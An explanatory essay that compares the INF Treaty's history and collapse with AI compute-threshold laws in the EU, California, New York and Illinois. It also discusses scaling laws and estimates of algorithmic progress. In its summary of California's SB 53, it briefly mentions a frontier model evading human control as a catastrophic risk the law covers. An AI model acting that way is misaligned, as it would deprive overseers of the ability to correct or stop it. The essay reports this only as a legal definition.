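The United States insisted from the beginning that the treaty be strictly bilateral so that British and French weapons would stay out of it.

The two governments still dealt with a third country's missiles in one case. West Germany owned 72 Pershing IAs, which had a range of about 750 km, and the United States held their nuclear warheads. Soviet negotiators would not accept a treaty that ignored these missiles, while American negotiators refused to bargain over an ally's property. Chancellor Kohl ended the deadlock on 26 August 1987 by promising, outside the treaty, to dismantle the missiles if it took effect. He was under heavy pressure from Moscow and his own coalition partner, and the missiles were already due for retirement in the early 1990s.

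In the late 1980s, by Anderson and Nelson's count, only eight countries could produce missiles with ranges above 300 km with little or no foreign help. By 2017, six countries had ballistic missiles in the 500 to 1,000 km class and six had them in the class above. China had the widest selection, with six types in the lower class and four in the upper, including the DF-26, which Chinese state media called an "aircraft carrier killer". That year Admiral Harry Harris, the commander of American forces in the Pacific, told Congress that about 95 per cent of China's missile force would have violated the treaty if China had been a party.

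Iran and North Korea built such missiles because neither could afford an air force to match its enemies', and a missile on a truck was a cheaper way to threaten American bases.

Russian leaders complained about this before American leaders did. Sergei Ivanov, the defence minister, talked to American officials in 2005 about possibly leaving the treaty. At a conference in Munich in February 2007, President Vladimir Putin named North Korea, South Korea, India, Iran, Pakistan and Israel as countries that had missiles forbidden to Russia. The complaint had some substance, because most of these countries are much closer to Russia than to the United States. But another Russian official, Anatoly Antonov, exaggerated it in 2014 when he said that almost 30 countries had intermediate-range missiles, far more than in Anderson and Nelson's figures. Some of the tallies behind those figures leave out American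 allies such as Israel, but that cannot account for so large a difference.

In October 2007 the United States and Russia invited other countries at the United Nations to discuss making the treaty global, but none joined. China had nothing to gain, because it would have had to destroy most of its missiles, while the United States had no ground-launched missiles of that range and would have kept its Tomahawks at sea. When President Donald Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave, he cited China's absence from the treaty as well as Russia's violation.

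### After August 2019

On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the withdrawal, the United States fired a Tomahawk more than 500 km from a ground launcher. The Precision Strike Missile passed its old limit of 499 km in a test in October 2021, and the army began planning a version that would fly more than 1,000 km. In April 2024 American soldiers took Typhon, a new launcher that fires Tomahawks, to the Philippines.

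In November 2024, Russia fired the Oreshnik, a missile in the range band the treaty had banned, at Dnipro. *Russia's New Oreshnik Ballistic Missile*, a page from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, relays Putin's explanation that Russia was responding to Ukrainian strikes on the Kursk and Bryansk regions with American ATACMS and British Storm Shadow missiles. The treaty would have allowed both had it still been in force, because the ATACMS is a tactical missile and the Storm Shadow is launched from aircraft.

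Russia ended its moratorium on deploying intermediate-range missiles on 4 August 2025, blaming American deployments in Europe and Asia. By the American account, Russia had never observed the moratorium, because it already had several battalions of the 9M729 when the moratorium began. In October, Ukraine's foreign minister said Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine since August. Belarus announced in December 2025 that Oreshniks had gone on duty there, and in January 2026 Russia fired another Oreshnik at the Lviv region, near the Polish border.

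In September 2026 Russia formally demanded that Japan remove Typhon launchers from its territory, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Demanded Japan Remove U.S. Typhon Missile Systems*. European governments are hurrying to build their own long-range missiles, most of them due from 2027, according to YAC News' *NATO plans deep strikes on Russian bases and factories if attacked* (2026), which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting.

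A new treaty would presumably have to include China, and that looks unlikely. In November 2026, the month of the first American-Russian-Chinese summit, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation published a commentary titled "Trump's nuclear trilateral long-shot".

### Did the arms race move into the gaps?

One reading of this history is that the treaty merely moved the arms race to weapons it did not cover. The designs of the Iskander and the Precision Strike Missile support this reading, as do the Kinzhal, Rumsfeld's submarine missiles and the American response to the 9M729. In 2018 the Pentagon decided to answer that Russian land-based missile with two nuclear weapons at sea, a low-yield warhead for submarine missiles and a new cruise missile, partly because European allies did not want more nuclear missiles on their soil.

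But other missiles are evidence of displacement only if governments would not have built or kept them without the treaty. The Tomahawk was already at sea before the treaty was signed in 1987. China was preparing for a war over Taiwan and for American intervention in it, and would very likely have built most of its missiles without the treaty. The number of nuclear weapons on tactical missiles and artillery in Europe fell sharply in the treaty's first years, when displacement should have increased it. The Lance replacement, the clearest attempt at that time to fill the gap under 500 km, never went into production.

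Both countries' return to ground-launched missiles also suggests that missiles on ships and aircraft were not full substitutes. The United States had a Tomahawk back on land within three weeks of the treaty's end in 2019, and Russia had risked the treaty itself for a ground-launched cruise missile when it already had good ones at sea. Ground launchers are cheaper than warships and easier to hide. Anderson and Nelson add that American officials expected ships and aircraft to face growing danger from Chinese and Russian defences. Missiles at sea and in the air therefore gave both militaries much of what they had lost, but they cost more and were less convenient.

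### What a 400 km missile can and cannot reach

The other reading is that the gap under 500 km was tolerable because a tactical missile cannot substitute for an intermediate-range one. Geometry supports this reading. The area a missile can reach grows with the square of its range, so a 2,000 km missile covers 25 times the area of a 400 km one, about 12.6 million square kilometres compared with half a million. From a base deep in Russia, a 2,000 km missile could reach many European capitals, while a 400 km missile could reach none.

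NATO's members reasoned this way in the late 1970s, when the allies turned down a US offer to replace its ageing short-range nuclear weapons in Europe. They wanted missiles that could reach the Soviet Union itself, which no number of Lance missiles could do from West Germany.

An army can make up for a missile's short range by moving its launchers forward. A missile with range R, launched from a distance d behind the border, can hit targets up to R − d beyond the border. A 480 km missile launched from 30 km behind the border therefore reaches 450 km into the neighbouring country, as far as a 2,000 km missile launched from 1,550 km behind the border. This works only if the army's country, or an ally, has territory close to the target.

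Russia has based Iskanders in Kaliningrad, its province between Poland and Lithuania. Warsaw is about 280 km from the city of Kaliningrad, and Berlin is just under 500 km from the province's western coast. From Moscow, a missile would need a range of roughly 1,150 km to hit Warsaw and 1,600 km to hit Berlin. The Congressional Research Service notes that Iskanders in Kaliningrad or Belarus can reach Poland and the Baltic states, but that Russia would still need about 2,000 km of range to cover Germany from farther east and 3,000 km to cover most of the other NATO members.

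NATO's border has also moved east, in its favour. In 1987 a 450 km missile in West Germany could not have reached the Soviet Union. Estonia joined the alliance in 2004, and its border is less than 150 km from St Petersburg. So the value of a missile just under the limit changed a great deal between 1987 and 2019, even though the limit stayed the same and the missile need not have improved.

A missile launcher near the border is within reach of the other side's cheaper weapons. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine doubles hits on Russian missile launchers, ramping up mid-range strikes* that Ukraine's defence ministry has confirmed hits on several Iskander systems in recent months. Commanders with weapons near the border are also under pressure to fire early. During the Cold War, NATO kept many short-range nuclear weapons near the front line in West Germany, where advancing troops would probably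 have overrun them if commanders had waited. A treaty that removes long-range missiles but leaves short-range ones near the border can therefore make the first days of a crisis more dangerous, even though it puts distant cities out of reach.

People who lived more than 500 km from any likely launcher could tolerate the gap. London, Paris and Washington could accept it fairly easily, but West Germany could not, and after 1991 neither could Poland or the Baltic states.

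### A success that could not adapt

Anderson and Nelson see the treaty as a success in its own time. It ended the crisis over the SS-20, and the two countries destroyed every missile they had promised to destroy. Its weakness, Anderson and Nelson argue, was that it fitted the circumstances of 1987 too closely to last. It was designed for a world in which two superpowers had nearly all of the advanced missiles, Europe was divided, and both sides shared an idea of nuclear stability, and it had no means of adjusting when those conditions ended.

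The treaty's text was partly at fault. The treaty had no end date, but the right to inspect ended in 2001, after 13 years. There were no regular review conferences, and the Special Verification Commission, the joint body for settling disputes, met only when one side asked. The commission met in October 2003 and apparently not again until November 2016, more than three years after American officials first confronted Russia about the 9M729. Anderson and Nelson recommend that future treaties include inspections for as long as the treaty lasts and regular reviews, like the conference that members of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty hold every five years.

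Regular meetings might well have made the dispute over the 9M729 public sooner. They seem less likely to have helped with China, which had already declined to join and would not have attended. Making the treaty easier to change could also have worked against its purpose. In 2005 Russia wanted permission to build the missiles again, and a review conference that granted it would have ended the ban fourteen years early.

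Anderson and Nelson write that Russia decided to violate the treaty after the October 2007 appeal failed, but the American intelligence director said in 2018 that development of the 9M729 had probably begun by the mid-2000s. If so, Russia was already working on the missile when it invited the rest of the world to join the ban.

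## How compute rules count training and what they require

Lawmakers who set a compute threshold have to decide which of a developer's calculations count as training, much as the drafters of the INF Treaty had to decide which of a missile's possible flights determined its range. Each superpower could track the other's ballistic missile tests, but lawmakers have to rely on developers, who count their own operations under every compute threshold enacted so far.

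### From parameters and tokens to a total

For a language model, developers usually start with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model processes during training. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. The model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the product to a running sum, which takes two operations. The training software then works backwards through the network to calculate how a small change in each parameter would have affected the error, which takes about four more.

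Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the estimate is

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and 38 per cent of California's threshold of 10^26. To reach California's threshold with the same architecture, Meta would have needed to train on about 41 trillion tokens. The formula leaves out some smaller items, so the second digit is unreliable, but no plausible correction would move this model across either threshold.

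A developer can check the result against its hardware. Suppose a data centre has 16,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, running at an average of 40 per cent of that speed. Together they perform 6.4 × 10^18 operations per second and need about 69 days for a run of this size. If the developer's records show that the run took twice as long on the same chips, one of its figures is probably wrong.

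Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, a design called a mixture of experts. For these models, N has to be the number of parameters used per token. For example, a model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active for each token, would need 4.5 × 10^24 operations to train on 15 trillion tokens, less than half the EU's threshold. Using the full trillion in the formula would give 9 × 10^25, close to California's threshold. The lower figure is the right one because the laws count the operations that chips perform, which don't depend on a model's size alone.

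### Which calculations count as training

Published estimates of training compute typically cover only the final pre-training run, leaving out test runs and later fine-tuning. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that there was no agreed standard when it appeared. Lawmakers have chosen wider definitions. In the EU, the total includes everything a developer does before release to improve the model's capabilities, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training text written by another model). The three American state laws with compute thresholds, in California, New York and Illinois, count the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications". In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and the developer adjusts it to favour the successful ones.

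The wording can greatly change the compute total for a model trained on synthetic data. A model that writes text performs only the first two of the six operations per parameter. If Llama 3.1 405B wrote 5 trillion tokens for a smaller model to learn from, it would perform about 4 × 10^24 operations. The EU's definition would count those operations towards the smaller model's total, putting it at 40 per cent of the threshold before its own training began. The state laws do not mention synthetic data, so a developer there could argue that generating it was preparation and not part of the "original training run".

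The rules also differ in which operations they count. California's threshold is 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", while Article 51 of the EU's Act, as ai-act-law.eu reproduces it, refers only to floating-point operations. Read literally, the EU threshold would miss a model trained entirely in integer arithmetic. Hardly anyone trains large models that way, so the gap is theoretical for now.

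### When a modified model becomes a new one

The INF Treaty did not define a missile "type", and the two governments later disagreed about whether two missiles were the same. AI developers constantly modify models, often ones built by another company, so lawmakers have had to face early the question of whether two models are the same.

In the EU, someone who significantly changes a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the Commission will generally presume a change is significant if it uses more than a third as much compute as the original model's training.

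For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. A company could therefore use more compute to modify this model than the EU's threshold for a new one and still not trigger the presumption. If the company cannot find out how much compute the original model took to train, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* puts this amount at 3.3 × 10^24, a third of 10^25, for the EU's most heavily regulated models. A company that does not know how much compute Meta used would face a limit almost four times stricter than one that does.

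California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a covered model as a new one after fine-tuning with more than 3 × 10^25 operations. Its successor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, sets no such threshold for fine-tuning. It defines a "frontier developer" as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations, so a start-up that lightly fine-tunes another company's frontier model does not become one. A frontier developer must publish a new report when it releases a "substantially modified" version of its own model. Large developers set much of this standard themselves, because they explain in their own safety documents how they decide which modifications are substantial.

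### Four laws and a revoked order

The American federal government set the first compute threshold and later dropped it. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers to give the government information about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including safety test results, and let the secretary of commerce revise the number. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. His administration has since created a voluntary scheme for frontier models, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that the administration let the director of the National Security Agency set the compute figure.

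State laws still use the revoked order's compute threshold. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's governor signed a law on 6 July, as WGLT reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a close copy of the other two.

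| Law | Compute threshold | Other test | Main duties | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (applies to these models since August 2025) | 10^25, counting all work to improve the model before release | none, and the Commission can add models below the line | notify the Commission, assess and reduce systemic risks | the Commission |
| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | 10^26, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | yearly revenue above $500 million for most duties | publish a safety framework and risk summaries, report serious incidents within 15 days | the legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
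| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | same as California | same as California | similar to California, but incident reports within 72 hours | the legislature, with yearly advice from a new state office |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (in stages from January 2027) | same as California | same as California | similar to New York, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | the legislature, with yearly advice from the emergency management agency |

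The EU has two compute thresholds. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. Its provider must then document the model and comply with copyright law. The higher threshold, 10^25, is for models with "systemic risk", which includes risks to safety and fundamental rights and the loss of human control over a model.

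The legal test in the European Commission's *Article 51* is whether a model has "high impact capabilities", and a model above the higher line, 10^25, is only presumed to have them. A provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model is an exception. The Commission can also classify a model below the line as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. It uses the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy, available tools and number of users. In the text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the Commission presumes that a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU has a large effect on the European market.

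The INF Treaty gave neither government a way to make such exceptions.

The American states use a firmer compute threshold and add a revenue test. Under SB 53, most duties apply only if the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations and the developer, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Meta easily passes the revenue test, but Llama 3.1 405B falls below the compute threshold. A start-up with almost no revenue and a model trained with 10^27 operations would pass the compute test but not the revenue test. It would have to publish some basic facts about the model and report serious incidents, but it would not need a safety framework. The law's fines of up to $1 million for breaking these transparency rules apply only to large developers.

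The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered models trained with both more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in 2024. At that price, the cost test would have raised the effective threshold to about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, and the threshold would have kept rising as chips became cheaper.

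SB 53 also defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades human control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

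Because this definition mentions only frontier models, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations cannot pose a "catastrophic risk" in the law's sense, whatever it can do. California's legislators acknowledged in the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose such a risk and require further legislation. They also made the law's whistleblower protection broader, so it covers safety staff at a frontier developer who report dangers from its smaller models.

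### Who does the counting

A provider in the EU must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 operations or of learning that it will. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* (2025) reports that the notice must include the compute estimate and the method behind it. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) include an annex on training compute, which gives officials and providers at least a common starting point.

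SB 53 does not require developers to disclose their compute. The report that accompanies a new frontier model must give the model's release date, languages, intended uses and a few similar facts. A developer that estimates its model's training compute at 9 × 10^25 operations can conclude that the law does not cover the model and need not tell anyone.

From January 2027, large developers in New York and Illinois will have to file statements identifying themselves and their main owners, and both states will publish lists of those that have filed. From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire independent auditors and give them access to unredacted documents. But a developer hires an auditor only once it qualifies as a large frontier developer, so the audits are unlikely to catch a company that has wrongly classified itself as below the threshold.

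All of these duties fall on developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts this with California's vetoed 2024 bill, which would also have put obligations on the companies that supply computing power. Those companies could have provided a second count of the compute used in training.

### How the numbers can change

The INF Treaty's 500 km limit did not change for 31 years, because changing it would have required both governments to agree. Compute thresholds are easier to change, though the procedures vary widely. The European Commission can amend the threshold in the EU AI Act through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. The Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so.

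An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have given the attorney general a similar power to adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators removed that power and instead asked the state's Department of Technology for yearly recommendations. In the same amendments, they raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

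The California Department of Technology stopped taking public comments on 1 June 2026, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The department has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The first two considerations favour compute over a capability evaluation. Compute does less well on the third, because outsiders have only estimates of it under the present law. The definitions must also keep up with the technology, which could lead the department to move away from a fixed number of operations.

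New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services write rules and add reporting requirements. But the 10^26 figure is in the statute itself, so the office can presumably only recommend a new one, in yearly reports that begin in 2028. Under Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the state's emergency management agency will make its first recommendations by January 2029, which is a long wait given the pace of AI development since 2023.

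### Compute as a first filter

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* agrees with Heim and Koessler that compute should serve only as a first filter, and adds that a threshold needs a mechanism for updating it. Training the most advanced models requires large amounts of compute, so a developer cannot easily avoid the measure by substituting other inputs for compute. The compute count is also objective enough for a court to apply, and a regulator could in principle verify it after training.

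According to the article, judges could also consider training compute even where no threshold exists. In a negligence case, for instance, a very large training run might help show that the developer should have foreseen the harm.

Cost is the most practical reason for a filter. Suppose a thorough safety review costs $500,000. By Heim and Koessler's estimate, a training run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in 2024, so the review would add about 7 per cent. At the same price per operation, a run of 10^23 operations would have cost about $70,000, and the review would cost about seven times as much as the training. Requiring the review for every model would therefore stop a lot of harmless work at universities and small companies, while requiring it only above 10^25 operations would barely affect the budgets of the developers covered.

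The filter's usefulness depends on the examination that follows it. In the EU, the provider has to evaluate the model and reduce its risks, under the Commission's supervision. In the three states, large developers must describe how they define and assess their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and how they respond when a model reaches one. The state legislators therefore set the number of operations that triggers the duties but let the companies set the capability thresholds, which are more important. However, under SB 53 a large developer can be fined for ignoring the framework it wrote.

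Even when a compute threshold is used only as a filter, it has to bear some relation to what models can do, and the evidence on training compute and capability has to show how close that relation is. But a filter can tolerate more error than a ban. If one in three models above the threshold were dangerous, a filter would waste two reviews for each dangerous model it found, while a ban would destroy two useful models for each dangerous one.

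### Why these laws do not abolish anything

The duties are mild partly because compute is a crude proxy, and partly because lawmakers know much less about what they are regulating than the negotiators of 1987 did. Both governments understood what an SS-20 or a Pershing II would do to a city, while AI legislators are still trying to find out which models are dangerous. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, describes a choice between acting too early, with policies that may not work, and acting too late. It presents the law as a way to produce the missing evidence, by making companies disclose how they manage risks and letting the state check what they report. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

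AI models are also worth more than missiles to their owners and to everyone else. An intermediate-range missile had no civilian use, so the governments that destroyed theirs lost only a weapon. California's legislators began SB 53 by listing benefits they expect from AI, including advances in medicine and wildfire forecasting. The models above the law's threshold are commercial products, and abolishing them would eliminate those benefits too.

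The treaty was also an exchange, and neither country would have given up its missiles alone. A state legislature has no one to trade with, so if California banned models trained with more than 10^26 operations, developers in China could keep training them and California would get nothing in return. This explanation is an inference from the treaty's history, but it is consistent with how outright bans are usually proposed, as international agreements.

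New York and Illinois come closest to a prohibition. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state unless it has filed its disclosure statement and paid its share of supervision costs. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million. This is a registration requirement, so any developer that meets it can go on training.

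### The general-purpose objection

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that comparing AI with weapons is a category error. In their account, arms control works by counting weapons and capping the number, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to an industrial base than to a class of missile. One model might produce legal briefs, phishing emails and protein designs in a single day, and an inspector would see no change in the inventory. Countries compete over chips, engineers, electricity and trained models, and Dodge and Hochberg think none of these is suitable for inspections or ceilings. They disclose that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the part of the article that contains this argument, and that they edited it.

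A general-purpose model cannot be classified by its use, because the same model can write briefs and phishing emails. The INF Treaty, by contrast, covered missiles that delivered weapons, and a government could usually tell such a missile from a research rocket.

But none of the four laws relies on that distinction, and none sets a cap. A developer may train as many models above 10^26 operations as it can afford. The state laws apply only to general-purpose models, because they define a frontier model as a kind of "foundation model", one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A model built only to forecast the weather would be exempt however much compute its developer used. Legislators treated generality as a reason for closer scrutiny, since a model that can do almost anything may be able to do something dangerous that its developer never intended.

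The reply is weaker against Dodge and Hochberg's target, a treaty with China. They mainly fear that China would sign an agreement and cheat while American companies obeyed it. A filter that works in California, where the attorney general can sue, would not remove that fear. Yet their own remedy, denying China advanced chips and the tools to make them, would work only if governments can identify and control at least some of the inputs. Their main objection is to depending on a rival's consent.

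The objection also has force against a real cap, even one that every country obeyed. A ban on training above some number of operations would forbid useful work, such as drafting legal briefs and designing new proteins, along with the dangerous work, whereas the ban on missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km prevented no such useful work. Supporters of a cap therefore need much stronger evidence that models above the line are dangerous than California needed to ask for a report.

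## How closely training compute tracks capability

The INF Treaty's range capability described what a finished missile could do, whereas training compute describes only what went into a model. The closest missile equivalent would be a treaty that regulated missiles by propellant weight, regardless of how far they flew. This analogy is an inference, but simple rocket arithmetic shows what such a treaty would miss.

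The imaginary missile with 3,000 kg of fuel and a 900 kg warhead flew about 450 km at an exhaust speed of 2,300 m/s. Suppose chemists find a propellant with an exhaust speed of 2,500 m/s. Range grows with the square of that speed, so the same weight of fuel would carry the missile about 535 km. A 3,000 kg limit on propellant would allow both missiles, but the INF Treaty would have banned the second as soon as it flew that far.

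A limit on propellant might still have worked reasonably well, because chemistry keeps exhaust speeds within a fairly narrow band. Nobody knows of a comparable constraint on training methods, and developers have improved those methods much faster than chemists have improved rocket fuel.

A capability evaluation is the AI counterpart of a missile test flight. It is a poorer measurement, because a model has many abilities and no single unit measures them all as the kilometre measures range.

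### Why more compute gives a better model

A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came, so the penalty is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 2.3 for one tenth. The model's loss is the average penalty, which researchers measure on text the model did not see in training. Perplexity is the same measurement on a different scale.

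The scaling law that links loss to parameters, data and compute is a power law, which makes a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, as Weng (2026) explains in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, give a widely used formula for it:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, as before. E is the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers find the other four numbers by fitting the formula to real training runs.

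Well-known fits put both exponents at roughly 0.3. At that value, increasing both parameters and tokens tenfold halves the last two terms and takes a hundred times the compute. The returns are slow but steady, so a developer can use small runs to forecast the results of a very large one.

The link from loss to ability is looser. Researchers often describe it with an S-shaped curve, in which a model fails a task almost completely until its loss is low enough, then improves quickly, then levels off. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues list exceptions to this pattern, including tasks on which accuracy stalls while loss keeps falling and tests on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. Because loss is an average over a huge number of tokens, a regulator cannot use it to predict at what scale a model will be able to help someone make a pathogen. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk,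 remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

The formula also holds only for one way of training. A better architecture or better data changes the fitted numbers, so the same compute achieves a lower loss. The formula covers only pre-training. Developers then add reinforcement learning, and distillation and additional inference compute can raise capability further.

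Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that lawmakers had largely based their rules on the assumption that larger pre-training runs were the way to more advanced AI, just when companies were turning to other methods.

### A threshold that loses its meaning

If developers need g times less compute each year to reach a given capability, the compute it takes after t years is

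C(t) = C₀ / g^t

where C₀ is the compute it took at the start. With g = 3, a capability that took 10^26 operations takes 3.3 × 10^25 a year later and 10^25 after about 2.1 years. By then a threshold of 10^26 covers only models well beyond the ones that lawmakers had in mind, though nobody has changed the law. The 500 km limit had no such problem. Better fuel would have made a missile fly farther, and the missile's range would have shown it.

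Falling hardware prices add to the effect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a yearly improvement of about 3 times for algorithms and about 1.3 times for the number of operations a dollar buys. Together they cut the cost of a given capability almost fourfold a year. Heim and Koessler put the cost of a run of 10^26 operations in 2024 at $70 million. At these rates, matching that run's capability would cost about $4.6 million after two years and $1.2 million after three. A group that wants to detect training to a given capability would therefore have to monitor more and more of the world's chips, or monitor a great many from the start.

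The number of models above any fixed compute threshold keeps growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median projection of 165 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. A regulator would have to raise the threshold to keep its workload steady, but lower it to keep covering the same capability.

### Estimates of the yearly gain

The rate of 3 comes from work published in 2024. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues put the range of estimates at roughly 2 to 6. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a newer, higher figure.

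To measure capability on a single scale, they first collected 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which are standard tests. They assumed that one number could describe each model's capability and another each benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. The shared scale let them compare models that had never been tested on the same benchmark. Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

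Then they separated the effect of compute from that of better methods. Meta had released three families of Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. Within a family, capability rose on average by 0.168 units for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. The most capable models of successive years improved by a further 0.297 units a year that their compute did not explain. The yearly gain is therefore

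g = exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The uncertainty is wide, ranging from 1 (no progress) to 50. The first two Llama families give central estimates of 5 and 4, and the third gives 20, which the researchers regard with suspicion. When they tracked the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones, they got 9. The result depends largely on a slope from three model families, all made by one company. The benchmark scores also include gains from reinforcement learning and from long reasoning during the test, which loss-based estimates leave out.

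Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, doubt that a single g exists. The 2024 work had put the gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold, or a factor of about 2.5 a year. Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known innovations from a small model and measured how much more compute it then needed. These innovations explained less than a tenfold gain, and they estimate that the ones they did not test add less than another factor of ten. Together, that makes the total gain at small scale less than 100-fold, or at most a factor of 1.5 a year.

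Most of the rest seems to depend on size. In 2017 researchers introduced the Transformer, the architecture of today's language models, which replaced an older one called the LSTM. In the experiments, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The advantage grows with compute, so some of the apparent steady stream of inventions may be one invention that helps more at larger scales. But the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the conclusions about frontier models are long extrapolations.

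AI companies have better data, but outsiders mostly hear rumours. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumours of a tenfold gain in efficiency a year and guesses how companies arrive at that figure. In his made-up example, a company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10^25 operations and finds that its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to match it, a gain of about 3. If the company instead tests the new methods at the previous year's scale of 10^25, they perform as well as the old methods would with 2.5 × 10^25, a gain of 2.5.

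A regulator needs a different figure, the least compute that can now reproduce last year's best model. Using less compute means training at a smaller scale, where innovations that depend on size help less. The companies' rates therefore probably overstate how fast a threshold loses its meaning, though this is an inference from Davidson and from Gundlach and colleagues.

| Yearly gain g | Basis | Time for 10^26 to become 10^25 |
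|---|---|---|
| 1.5 at most | small models, Gundlach and colleagues | more than 5 years |
| 3 | 2024 estimate | 2.1 years |
| 6 | most capable models, Ho and colleagues | 1.3 years |
| 9 | best algorithms, Ho and colleagues | just over 1 year |
| 10 | rumours that Davidson mentions | 1 year |

President Biden's order set the threshold of 10^26 operations in October 2023, a little over three years ago. Even at the older rate of a factor of 3 per year, the capability that 10^26 operations would have produced then takes about 3 × 10^24 now, a third of the EU's lower threshold of 10^25.

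### Frontier models below 10^26

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave direct evidence of the drift on 4 December 2026. He said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of capability, each took less than 10^26 operations to train, and some took much less. He attributed many recent gains to better algorithms and expects faster progress as AI takes over more of the research on them. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported the statement in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

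Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 had passed 10^26 operations in February 2025. A model that advanced the frontier in 2026 was presumably more capable than Grok-3. California's threshold would therefore cover Grok-3 but miss the more capable model. This could not happen with a range limit, because a missile that flies farther has a longer range by definition.

Anthropic had supported SB 53 and its threshold of 10^26 as a starting point, but since June it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish said the lower figure might affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. Anthropic deserves some credit for candour in asking for a stricter rule on itself, although the statement also advertises its efficiency.

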